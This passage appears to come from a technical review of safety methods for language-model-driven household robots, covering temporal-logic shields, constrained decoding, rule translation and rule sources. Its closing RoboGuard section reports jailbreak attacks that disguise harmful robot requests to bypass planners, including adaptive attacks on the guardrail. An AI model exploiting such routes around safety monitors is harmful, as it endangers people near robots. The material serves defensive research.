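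Wu and colleagues justify the vote by noting that a translator that is right more than half the time becomes very reliable when many of its answers are compared. That holds when the errors are independent. The vote raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm. If the 200 formulas were independent, the vote would almost never have failed, so the translator must tend to repeat the same mistake on certain commands.

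The mask allows slow plans as well as quick ones. To get quicker plans, Wu and colleagues searched the automata for valid plans, timed them in simulation and trained the planner on the fastest, using about 37,000 examples for the drone and 29,000 for the arm.

They tested the system on 500 simulated drone tasks and 500 simulated arm tasks, each with one to five constraints. The drone had to visit rooms in a twelve-room building, and the arm had to move coloured blocks into boxes. The table gives the percentage of plans that met the whole specification, then the percentage that completed the task whether or not they broke a constraint.

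| Planner | Drone | Planning time | Arm | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6 / 78.2 | 2.2 s | 30.8 / 66.0 | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4 / 91.8 | 28.1 s | 73.2 / 86.2 | 52.3 s |
| Search of the automaton, no language model | 84.6 / 84.6 | 140.7 s | 74.0 / 74.0 | 138.5 s |
| SELP without the mask | 80.8 / 95.4 | 2.9 s | 69.6 / 88.4 | 3.5 s |
| SELP without training on fast plans | 77.8 / 84.6 | 10.1 s | 81.4 / 87.0 | 11.9 s |
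| SELP | 95.2 / 100 | 6.4 s | 93.6 / 99.4 | 7.6 s |

The mask raised safety by 14 points for the drone and 24 for the arm. It also made the drone's safe plans about 8% slower to fly, since it sometimes ruled out the planner's quickest route. The automaton search failed only when it exceeded its limit of 300 seconds per task. A planner trained on drone tasks still met the specification in 87.2% of arm tasks, partly because the mask works the same way in both.

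If the formula were correct and the plan were finished, the mask would allow no violations. Mistranslated formulas probably explain many of the remaining failures, though 4.8% of drone plans failed and only 2% of drone translations were wrong.

SELP's mask uses the same test as the Safety Chip, so it too can permit an action that leads to a dead end, such as picking up the chicken while the fridge is closed. The problem didn't arise in these tests because the drone can fly to any room at any time.

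### Why a mask distorts the plan

A mask treats a step that rarely leads to a valid plan the same as one that always does. Suppose the glove rule applies and the model is choosing between A, walking to the oven, and B, putting on the gloves. It gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. After A, the model nearly always opens the oven at once, so only 1% of its continuations obey the rule, whereas all of them do after B. Both steps have at least one valid continuation, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1.

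Now suppose we let the model write 1,000 complete plans and throw away those that break the rule. About 900 start with A, of which 9 survive. About 100 start with B, and all of them survive. So about 92% of the valid plans start with the gloves. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(a | plan is valid) ∝ p(a) · P(plan is valid | a).

The weight of A is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, the weight of B is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and 0.1/0.109 ≈ 0.92.

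The masked plan still obeys the rule. But once the robot has walked to the oven, the mask blocks the model's most likely next step, and the model has to continue with one it gave a very low probability, such as waiting or ending the plan.

The distortion also occurs with less extreme numbers. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes three binary digits at random, under a rule that exactly one of them must be 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3. With a mask, the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so 100 comes up half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each.

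Discarding invalid plans gives the right probabilities but takes far too long when few plans are valid. Calculating P(plan is valid | a) exactly is impractical because it involves every possible continuation. Dang and colleagues estimate it with a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model's output. This model is simple enough to combine with the automaton, which lets them add up all the continuations step by step. They also generate several texts in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. The remaining bias disappears as the number of texts grows.

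The estimate's gain over the mask was modest in tests. With 16 parallel texts, accuracy on function calls was 71.6% with the estimate and 69.7% with the mask. On database queries, the estimate did better with four or more parallel texts but worse with one (56.2% against 59.8%). Generation was 3 to 10 times slower than with no constraint.

### Weighing whole actions

For robot plans, the estimate has to cover both the format of the text and the state of the house. A single automaton for both would need a state for every combination. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, calculate that for a typical VirtualHome task this would take 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory. They use two automata instead. One reads tokens and checks the format. The other reads whole actions, which they call meta-tokens, and tracks the skills' preconditions, the rules about order and the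 goal. The two meet in the formula

P(valid | text) = Σ P(a | text) · P(format is correct | text, a) · P(rules and goal are met | actions so far, a),

summed over every action a that the model might be in the middle of writing. If the text so far is "open", the sum covers opening the fridge, the drawer and so on, each weighted by how likely the model is to mean it. The split is exact provided that each sequence of actions has only one permitted spelling, and it reduces the memory to 1.6 gigabytes.

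The action automaton includes the effects of each skill, so if the goal requires the chicken to end up in the fridge, it gives picking up the chicken a weight of zero while the fridge is closed. But it assumes that every skill has its intended effect, so unlike a synthesised shield with the right model, it doesn't protect against a gripper that drops things.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They used VirtualHome and a second household simulator, BEHAVIOR, and asked the model for either a list of actions or a list of subgoals. Each entry gives the percentage of plans that reached the goal, then the percentage that ran to the end.

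| Method | VirtualHome actions | VirtualHome subgoals | BEHAVIOR actions | BEHAVIOR subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 21.3 / 23.6 | 48.8 / 58.0 | 10 / 16 | 22 / 29 |
| Mask for format only | 1.4 / 97.3 | 0.0 / 96.0 | 12 / 20 | 19 / 31 |
| Mask for format, rules and goal | 81.7 / 87.5 | 88.7 / 92.6 | 33 / 85 | 38 / 51 |
| Weights that treat all actions as equally likely | 90.7 / 97.7 | 88.4 / 93.2 | 36 / 89 | 41 / 59 |
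| Weights that imitate the language model | 90.4 / 97.7 | 89.9 / 93.5 | 34 / 89 | 36 / 66 |
| Search of the automaton, no language model | 83.8 / 93.1 | 72.5 / 79.0 | 31 / 77 | 52 / 64 |

In VirtualHome, masking for format alone produced plans that nearly always ran but almost never completed the task. When asked to turn on a light, the model wrote only that the character was next to the light, which was already true. The simulator accepted this as a successful run. In BEHAVIOR, the same mask hardly changed how often plans ran or completed the task.

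The collapse in VirtualHome is weak evidence of masking bias, because the format mask contains no information about the goal and so does not rule out an empty plan. A fairer comparison is between the third row and the two below it, which use the same automata and differ only in whether the decoder masks actions or weights them. Weighting raised success by 9 points on VirtualHome actions. On the other three tests, the difference was at most 3 points, and masking did better on two of them. Most of the improvement over the unconstrained model came from the automata. On BEHAVIOR subgoals, searching the automaton with no language model did better than every other method.

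The weights that imitate the language model come closest to Bayes' rule, but they did no better overall than the uniform ones. The researchers attribute this to required steps that the model almost never generates. In about 100 million sampled tokens, Llama 3 never generated a step for plugging in an appliance, so weights that imitate it count against that step even when the task requires it. Correct conditioning preserves the model's tendencies, so it helps only to the extent that those tendencies are good.

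The method slows generation only slightly, and building the automata for a task takes about three seconds. It also transferred to two newer models without retraining, raising Qwen3-8B from 50.8% to 90.7% on VirtualHome actions. However, it needs a formal goal and a description of the objects. VirtualHome prompts supplied 82% of the preconditions, but BEHAVIOR prompts supplied only 24%, and most of the rest came from a public database of object types.

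On a physical xArm7 robot, the system produced a valid plan in all 60 trials of three tabletop tasks, while the unconstrained model did so in 3. The arm completed the task in 51 trials, and the rest failed because of errors in perception or grasping. The guarantee of a valid plan depends on what the robot has recognised through its cameras, because the automaton starts from that information. If the automaton shows that no valid plan exists, the decoder reverts to checking only the plan's format. That may be reasonable in a benchmark, but for safety a household robot should refuse the task.

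### Robot policies that choose movements

Some robots choose movements directly instead of writing a plan. Their policy is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug", and assigns a probability to each of a few small movements, such as rolling 20 centimetres forward or turning by 30 degrees. Each token is one movement, so the mismatch between tokens and actions disappears. But while a decoder can compute what a text will be after the next word, the robot's position after the next movement depends on physics.

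*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) therefore predicts the result of each candidate movement with a unicycle model, which calculates the robot's next position and heading from its current ones. Its rules are STL safety formulas that require the robot to stay out of certain regions, stay inside others, visit one region before another, or never return to a region after leaving it. *SafeDec* offers two ways to use the prediction.

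The hard version masks every movement whose predicted result breaks the rule. The soft version calculates the STL robustness r of each predicted path and adds a bonus to the movement's score z, the number that the policy converts into a probability:

new z = z + β · exp(α · r).

Suppose α = 1 and β = 10, and two movements have robustness +0.2 and −0.1. Their bonuses are 12.2 and 9.0, so the odds of choosing the safer movement over the other rise about 24-fold. The movement predicted to be unsafe can still be chosen. Kapoor and colleagues defend this because the prediction may be slightly wrong and the movement may be safe, but the same kind of error could also make an unsafe movement look safe.

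They tested three policies in simulated homes, with 200 episodes for each combination of policy, rule and decoder. The table gives the range over the three policies and three of the rules.

| Decoder | Rule satisfied | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 71–84% | 79–82.5% |
| Unsafe movements replaced by a default, such as turning on the spot | 100% | 66.5–78.5% |
| Hard mask | 100% | 69.5–81% |
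| Soft weights | 83–96% | 74–83.5% |

The second row is in effect a post-posed shield with a fixed fallback. The hard mask satisfied the rules equally often and completed between 0.5 and 5 percentage points more tasks, because the policy could still choose among the remaining movements. Kapoor and colleagues define the ideal decoder by correct conditioning, as in the glove example, but the hard mask is still an ordinary mask, and neither version calculates whether a valid continuation is likely.

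The hard mask's guarantee depends on the unicycle model. When the researchers added random errors of about 1 centimetre and 1 degree per step, satisfaction fell slightly. The mask checks only one step ahead, so it wouldn't be enough for a robot that needs a metre to brake.

### Checking the rest of the errand

Checking one movement at a time can't enforce a deadline. If a robot has to reach its charger within 60 steps, no single movement breaks the rule until the time is up. In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) add a recovery policy trained only to satisfy the formula. Their system simulates each candidate movement, followed by the recovery policy until the formula's time limit, and accepts the movement if the whole simulated path satisfies the formula. As with their earlier shield for charging deadlines, the robot can wander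 while it has time to spare and has to head for the charger once it doesn't.

Yüksel and Aksaray treat this as an optimisation problem in which they seek the probabilities with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy's own, subject to all the probability going to movements that pass the test. The solution is again to mask the movements that fail and rescale the rest, so the method improves on SafeDec only in the test that decides what to mask.

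Their proof resembles the one for the winning region. If the recovery policy can satisfy the formula from the start, its next movement always passes. Every permitted movement leads to a state from which the recovery policy can still succeed, so the robot never runs out of permitted movements. The proof assumes that the motion model is exact and that nothing else in the house moves, whereas a synthesised shield allows for every response in its model. If the real robot has drifted and no movement passes, the system hands control to the recovery policy, with no guarantee that it will succeed.

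In one simulated example, a robot was told to find an alarm clock, with one in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. Without a constraint, it went to the bedroom. When it had to dock at its charger within 150 steps and stay out of the bedroom for 160 steps, it charged first and then found the clock in the bathroom.

In a larger test, the robot had to find a laptop while also visiting three regions within 180 steps and avoiding two others. The three unmodified policies, which had no information about the rule, never satisfied it. With the method, all three satisfied it in all 200 runs, but some found the laptop less often. The success rate of one policy, FLaRe, fell only from 100% to 99%, while that of another, SPOC, fell from 81.5% to 71.5%, or to 59% with a different recovery policy. A cautious recovery policy fails from more states, so the system blocks more harmless movements.

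### Safe movements that lead nowhere

Distribution shaping asks whether a specialised recovery policy could still satisfy the rule. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, ask how likely the robot's own policy is to finish the task safely if it simply carries on. They prove that, in the simplest case, the correct weight of a movement is

p(a) · P(the policy completes the task safely | a),

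where the second factor averages over both the policy's later choices and the uncertain response of the world. This is the calculation from the glove example with physics added. A movement can be harmless in itself and still have a weight of zero, which they call a safe dead end. Another controller might be able to escape from it, so a synthesised shield might permit the same movement.

Calculating the second factor would require simulating many futures at every step. Nguyen and colleagues' practical decoder, VICS-G, replaces it with a score based on recent experience, such as whether the robot has just tried a movement and failed. The decoder intervenes only when there is a warning sign, such as when the policy is about to repeat a movement that caused a collision. The researchers say the score doesn't certify that a safe route remains.

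| Method | What it checks | Motion model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDec, hard mask | the next predicted position | unicycle model, one step | safety rules hold if the predictions are right and a permitted movement remains |
| SafeDec, soft weights | the same | the same | none |
| Distribution shaping | the path up to the formula's time limit | exact, deterministic model and a map | the formula holds, including its deadlines, if the recovery policy can satisfy it from the start |
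| VICS-G | recent failures and nearby hazards | no simulated futures | none |

Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G on three simulated tasks with two policies each. It lowered the average safety cost in all six settings, by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy's. Their adaptation of SafeDec's soft version had a lower cost in every setting, but its task success was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points lower and its episodes were shorter. A robot that stops early has less time to collide with things, so cost alone is a poor measure.

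It is less clear that the score for future prospects caused the improvement. Removing only that score raised the average cost in four of the six settings. In one of the other two, a search for objects, including the score raised the cost and reduced success by 3 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the simpler rule of not repeating a movement that has just failed.

They also tried simulating the futures directly. At one early decision per episode, they ran four continuations for each of up to three movements. The share of tasks completed with no safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, a difference of four episodes in 172.

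## How are rules stated in plain language turned into temporal logic?

Shields, monitors and constrained decoders enforce whatever formula they receive, even if it mistranslates the original rule. Yang and colleagues illustrate the translation step of their Safety Chip with the rule "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". A translator must work out which objects the speaker means, which propositions describe them, and which temporal operators connect the propositions.

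### From a sentence to a formula

The Safety Chip's translator follows the design of Lang2LTL, a system that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*. It handles the pie rule as follows:

1. A language model copies out the phrases that refer to things: "pie", "fish" and "fridge".
2. The system matches each phrase to an object in its database. It converts the phrase and each object's description into vectors r and z, and picks the object with the highest cosine similarity, r·z / (‖r‖ ‖z‖). Here "fish" becomes *salmon*.
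3. It replaces the phrases with letters, which gives "Don't pick up A before putting B in C". A language model translates this into ¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C).
4. It puts the object names back.

The letters serve the same purpose as those in SELP. Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 commands paired with formulas and swapped the letters to get 49,655 training sentences, based on 47 formula shapes.

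The matching step always returns the nearest entry, even if it is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' published example, the sentence mentions a fridge, but the final formula puts the salmon in the freezer. In a kitchen with both appliances, the robot would have to put the salmon in the freezer before it could touch the pie. Lang2LTL also picks at random between two objects with the same description, and it doesn't resolve pronouns such as "it".

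On commands about places in 21 cities, Lang2LTL found the right phrases 98.0% of the time and matched them correctly 98.2% of the time, but only 81.8% of its final formulas were correct. Most of the errors therefore seem to come from the third step, for which Liu and colleagues trained a small model with 220 million parameters. The model's most common error was to produce a valid formula whose shape didn't match any known type of rule. In tests with a robot in two buildings, the system translated 52 of 58 commands correctly. It could handle "at least three times" and "at most 5 times" separately, but it failed on "Visit the counter at least 2 times and at most 5 times".

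### Writing the formula as code

Language models are trained on far more Python than temporal logic, so *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a short Python function that builds the formula from ready-made parts. In this style, the core of the pie rule would be `ltl_until(ltl_not(pie_grabbed), fish_in_fridge)`. The model first writes a comment explaining the instruction, then the code. Running the code prints the formula with every operator in a legal position. If the code crashes, the system sends the error message back to the model, which tries again.

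With GPT-4o, this method translated between 98.9% and 99.9% of commands correctly on three datasets about drones, tidying rooms and picking up objects. A comparison system that asked GPT-4o for the formula directly scored between 95.2% and 98.7%. Rabiei and colleagues also tested both methods on 45 tasks for a physical robot:

| Model and method | Task succeeded | Wrong meaning | Invalid formula |
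|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, code | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, formula directly | 32 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, formula directly | 17 | 15 | 13 |

For the smaller model, writing code eliminated all 13 invalid formulas, but only three more tasks succeeded because most of the formulas were now valid but wrong. The larger model benefited more, and much of its gain depended on the written explanation, without which successes fell from 42 to 34.

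A parser can confirm that a formula is well formed, and a program such as Spot can confirm that it is equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both. For example, ¬F ¬a is equivalent to G a. But no program can confirm from the formula alone that it expresses what the speaker meant, because the reference is itself somebody's reading of the sentence, and the dataset scores above measure agreement with such a reference.

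### Asking for help

A translator that is right 95% of the time would be more useful if it could tell when it might be wrong. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, build the formula one symbol at a time and ask for help when the next symbol is uncertain:

1. The system asks GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol, which may be an operator or a proposition. It discards invalid answers, merges synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle", and calculates each answer's share of the rest.
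2. It keeps every answer whose share is at least 1 − q. If only one is left, it adds that symbol to the formula.
3. If several are left, a second model, DeepSeek v3, goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps only the answers on both models' lists.
4. If several answers still remain, a person chooses one. If none of them is right, the translation stops.

The number q comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's confidence into a guarantee. The researchers first run the procedure on D sentences whose correct formulas they know. For each sentence, they find the lowest share that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step, and subtract it from 1 to get a score. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and set q to the score at position ⌈(D + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the allowed error rate.

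With 200 sentences and α = 0.05, q is the 191st smallest score. If q is 0.7, the system keeps any answer with a share of at least 0.3. The score of a new sentence from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 201 scores. It is therefore no higher than q with probability at least 191/201, or about 95%, and in that case the correct symbol is never dropped. Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the final formula is correct with probability at least 1 − α, as long as the person always picks the correct symbol when it is on the list.

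They calibrated the system on delivery tasks and tested it on other delivery tasks, then on unfamiliar tasks such as relaying messages and greeting people. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas, followed by the percentage of sentences for which the system asked a person.

| Target | Delivery tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4 / 0 | 79.5 / 3.5 |
| 97% | 96.8 / 2.5 | 80.5 / 4 |
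| 99% | 99.2 / 4 | 84.5 / 6 |

On delivery tasks, the results were close to the targets, and the system rarely needed a person's help. Without the second model, it would have asked for help with 30% to 37% of the sentences. It got 87.4% of the formulas right when it used GPT-4o's most frequent answer at every step, much as SELP uses the largest group of equivalent formulas.

The guarantee doesn't apply to unfamiliar tasks, and the system gives little warning of this. With a 99% target, it got 15.5% of the formulas wrong but asked for help with only 6% of the sentences. In most failures, at least one model's list didn't include the correct symbol. A household that adds a new kind of rule therefore can't assume the translation is right just because the system asked no questions. The guarantee is also an average over sentences, so even with a 99% target, the errors could fall on the most important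 rules.

Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument. This requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step, so a robot that starts anywhere else fails immediately. The correct formula, F(monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument), requires the robot to be there only from the moment it takes the picture.

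Another sentence had two defensible translations. It told the robot to avoid a region until it reached a certain street "while" making a delivery. This could mean that the robot may start the delivery at once or that it must reach the street first. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading as their reference and counted the other as an error. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the robot's user reads such sentences differently from the person who supplied the calibration formulas.

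GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models probably misplace fewer brackets. But even a better model can't determine from an ambiguous sentence alone which meaning the speaker intended.

### Before, after and once

The pie rule is ambiguous in the same way as the glove rule. Translating it with the until operator instead of weak until requires the robot to eventually put the salmon in the fridge. Even if the robot's only task were to vacuum the hall, the Safety Chip would prevent it from finishing until it had put the salmon away.

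For such rules, Yang and colleagues use until in the pie example, but weak until in the examples in their translation prompt and in the rules in their book-delivery run. Earlier work also used both operators. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) uses until for avoiding a place until some condition holds, and Liu and colleagues changed this to weak until when they adopted the pattern.

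The choice between until and weak until makes no difference if the robot has to do the restricted thing anyway. For example, "Go to the store, but only after the bank" becomes F store ∧ (¬store U bank). Replacing until with weak until gives an equivalent formula, because the robot must reach the store and can't do so without visiting the bank first. The choice matters for pure prohibitions, which are common among safety rules.

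"After" can make a prohibition last too long. Yang and colleagues' prompt includes the sentence "if you open A, you can never open B after that", with the formula G(is_open(A) → G ¬is_open(B)). If a translator applied this shape to "Don't touch the salad after handling raw chicken", the result would be

G(chicken → G ¬salad).

The robot could then never touch salad again, even after washing its gripper. The speaker probably meant G(chicken → (¬salad W washed)), which allows salad again after washing. The sentence doesn't mention washing, so the translator would have to add that condition.

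A limit of one visit raises the question of what counts as a visit. Menghi and colleagues' pattern for an upper limit, applied to "Go into the nursery only once", gives ¬F(nursery ∧ X F nursery). This counts time steps, so a robot that spends two steps in the nursery has broken the rule without leaving the room. Liu and colleagues rewrote the pattern to count separate visits. A shorter formula equivalent to theirs is

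¬F(nursery ∧ F(¬nursery ∧ F nursery)),

which forbids being in the nursery, leaving and coming back.

Specialists make mistakes with such rules too. Yang and colleagues' prompt pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with ¬is_grabbed(A) W agent_at(B), which reverses the two propositions. If a robot must pick up a torch before entering the cellar, this formula instead forbids it from picking up the torch until it has entered the cellar.

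### Can people check the formulas?

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying how people understand LTL after a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL. They surveyed students on a university logic course in three successive years, as well as 29 researchers who had used LTL. Participants translated short formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

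| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the kitchen rule would be (kitchen ∧ stove_on) → X kitchen, which applies only to the first step. If the stove is off when the robot starts, the robot satisfies the rule no matter what it does later. A common error in reading them was treating "until" as "weak until". Half of the students in the 2021 group, 9 of the 11 in the 2022 group, and two of the researchers did this.

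Yang and colleagues cite this study to support having a language model write the formulas and an expert approve them. The figures suggest that reading formulas is easier than writing them. But participants did not have to check whether a formula matched an intended meaning, and a 15% error rate on short formulas is high for a safety check. If a reviewer misread each formula independently with that probability, the chance of reading all of ten formulas correctly would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Not every misreading would lead to a wrong approval, since most of the formulas would be correct.

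The bigger difficulty is that people and translators can make the same mistake. If the speaker wants only to specify the order of events and the translator writes until, a reviewer who reads until as weak until will see the meaning they expected and approve the formula. In the Safety Chip experiments, checking worked well enough for every run to be safe, but the experts had also written the English rules, so they knew what each one was meant to say. A householder would know what they meant but usually couldn't read the formula, while an outside expert could read the formula but wouldn't know what the householder meant.

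### Patterns and example traces

Specification patterns let people choose between possible meanings of a rule without reading formulas. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 descriptions of robot missions from the robotics literature and derived 22 patterns from them. Each pattern has a name, an English description, a formula with blanks for the places and events, and examples of traces that satisfy or violate it. The PsALM tool lets users combine the patterns in structured English and generates the formulas.

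Their first example is "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office". The table lists four of the patterns and shows which of four possible routes satisfy each one.

| Pattern | Kitchen, office | Office, kitchen | Office, kitchen, office | Kitchen, hall, kitchen, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit: both places, in any order | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequenced visit: the office at some point after the kitchen | yes | no | yes | yes |
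| Ordered visit: also no office before the first kitchen visit | yes | no | no | yes |
| Strict ordered visit: also no second kitchen visit before the office | yes | no | no | no |

An expert who wants an ordered visit may write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which specifies only a sequenced visit. The ordered version also needs ¬office U kitchen. A reading that is too strict can leave a task with no valid route. This happened with some tasks when Rabiei and colleagues tested their system on game maps, because the way to an early goal led through a later one, which the formula forbade reaching first.

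Menghi and colleagues also examined 441 mission requirements, mostly from tools that robot developers use, and found most of them ambiguous. Their patterns could produce 1,154 (92%) of the 1,251 existing formal specifications they checked. The patterns mainly concern movement and the timing of actions, so they contain little about which household actions are dangerous. A pattern can also contain a choice the user doesn't notice, such as the "until" operator in the avoidance pattern.

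Example traces can help settle such choices. If a translator is unsure which of two formulas is right, a program can search for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. The system can then describe that trace to the speaker, who doesn't need to know any logic to say whether it is acceptable. For the pie rule, it could ask: "The robot vacuums the hall and stops. The pie is untouched and the fish is still on the worktop. Is that all right?" If the answer is yes, the rule needs weak until.

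Greenman and colleagues' results give some support to this approach. Of the 116 answers that researchers gave about whether a trace satisfied a formula, only 4 showed signs of a misconception. Describing a trace in everyday terms should be easier still, because the speaker doesn't have to interpret a formula. But a trace can separate only readings that the system has generated. If neither candidate formula mentions washing, no trace chosen to separate them will reveal that washing should end the salad ban.

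The other option is back-translation, in which a program turns the formula into English and the speaker compares the result with the original rule. Quartey argues more generally that people should be able to inspect a robot's interpretation of an instruction, since the robot can respond fluently without revealing it. But a word-for-word back-translation can hide the problem it is meant to reveal. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone who renders a formula as "Red is on until Green is on" hasn't shown whether they understand it, because the English "until" leaves open whether green must ever come on. A more useful back-translation of the pie rule would have two sentences: "The robot must not pick up the pie before the fish goes into the fridge. It must also put the fish in the fridge at some point, even if nobody wants the pie." A speaker who cared only about the order would probably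 object to the second sentence.

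## Where do the safety rules for open-ended household tasks come from?

Somebody has to think of a rule before it can be translated into temporal logic. A home contains dangers that nobody has listed, and whether an action is dangerous often depends on what is around it. For example, a bowl can go in the microwave unless the bowl has a metal spoon in it, and wiping a stove burner is harmless if it is cold.

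Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, wrote down 41 such hazards for a benchmark of household planners. They define each one by an action, the kinds of object involved and the properties that make the action dangerous. In temporal logic, the burner hazard would become

G(burner_hot → ¬wipe_burner).

The list has only 41 hazards, but in 181 simulated rooms they produced 732,370 combinations of a scene and a safe or unsafe action. Farag and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the list may omit rare hazards and that the rooms mainly reflect European and North American homes.

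### Experts, householders and hospital records

Experts can write exact rules about a robot's own body. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, took theirs from standards for industrial robots, including one that limits the power and force of robots working beside people. In one of their examples, a robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and must not lift anything heavier. That rule is the same in every house. But no standard, including ISO 13482, a separate one for personal-care robots, can specify details that differ between houses, such as which cupboard holds the bleach or which child is allergic to nuts.

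Householders know these things, and systems such as the Safety Chip let them state rules in English, but they have to foresee the danger. Accident records can help with dangers that people tend not to foresee. Jindal and colleagues build test scenarios from the records of a United States system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from the emergency departments of roughly 100 hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A designer could also search the reports for rules. The reports mostly describe what people do to themselves and each other, so they would miss accidents that only a robot is likely to cause. Jindal and colleagues point out that waiting for records of robot accidents would mean letting people get hurt first.

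### Examples or written guidelines?

A designer can also give a planner examples of safe behaviour instead of rules. Farag and colleagues compared the two approaches on 243 simulated tasks, such as boiling a potato. The scenes averaged 96 objects and 12 hazards, and every task had at least one safe plan. Some prompts included two example plans that avoided hazards, and others included guidelines that summarised the benchmark's hazards. The table gives the percentage of plans that completed the task without triggering any hazard.

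| Model | No safety information | Examples | Guidelines | Both | Both, and the model reviews its plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 58 | 67 | 76 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 64 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 | 44 | 43 | 53 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16 | 40 | 19 | 37 | 36 |

Examples helped all four models, while guidelines did little for Qwen2.5-72B, the smallest improvement in the table. Adding the guidelines nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score, so much of the danger came from hazards it had missed without them. But with the guidelines in its prompt, only 70% of its plans were free of hazards, though 93% reached the goal. A shield built from the same rules could block many of the remaining violations, but not hazards missing from the rules.

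### Letting a language model write the rules

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, have a language model write new rules whenever the robot's surroundings change. Their system, RoboGuard, works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts, a designer supplies a few general rules in English and a list of the functions the robot can run, such as *goto* for driving to a place and *inspect* for examining an object. In the main experiments there were three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and stay out of hazardous areas.
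2. As the robot moves, it builds a scene graph. The nodes are places and objects, and the links show which places connect and where the robot can reach each object.
3. A language model receives the rules, the functions and the graph, but never the user's instructions. It reasons through each rule step by step and writes LTL formulas for the current scene, such as G ¬goto(construction_area).
4. The system turns the formulas into a single automaton, as the Safety Chip does.
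5. A separate language model, which does receive the user's instructions, proposes a plan. The automaton reads the plan one action at a time, and the plan passes if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

The model that writes the rules doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a hostile user can't simply tell it to ignore the rules. Each atomic proposition is a function call, so the system can check it by reading the plan, without estimating anything from a camera image. For example, in a scene with two regions and only the *goto* function, the propositions are goto(region_1) and goto(region_2).

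Propositions about actions can miss what matters, however. To keep the robot from obstructing a place, RoboGuard's prompt suggests a formula of the form

G(goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit)).

A plan that ends with driving to the exit violates this formula, but a plan that drives to the exit and then inspects the door satisfies it. The robot is still in the doorway, but its last action isn't goto(exit). A proposition about the robot's position would avoid this problem.

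The paper describes the last stage as synthesising a plan that follows the user's wishes as closely as the safety rules allow, but its published algorithm only checks a proposed plan. It returns the plan if the automaton accepts it, and otherwise returns the safety specification, which is a set of formulas and not a list of actions. After a rejection, another component must find a compliant plan or stop the robot. If a plan contains nine harmless actions and one forbidden one, the algorithm rejects the whole plan, whereas the Safety Chip would reject only the forbidden action. Both systems are monitors and not shields in the strict sense.

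### RoboGuard's results

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against attempts to misuse the robot. They wrote 70 harmful requests, ten for each of seven kinds of behaviour, including surveillance, blocking exits and injuring people. They tried each request in three simulated settings, two indoors and one outdoors, with places and objects added or removed at random. The planner and the rule-writing model both used GPT-4o.

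| How the harmful request reached the planner | Unsafe behaviour without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Disguised with a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Disguised by an automated attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same attack, adapted to RoboGuard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| The same attack, with access to its decisions, formulas and scene graph | not tested | 5.2% |

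The robot completed all the harmless tasks both with and without RoboGuard. These tasks were simple, such as finding a place to sit or checking whether a door was closed, so the result provides little evidence about how often the rules would interfere with housework.

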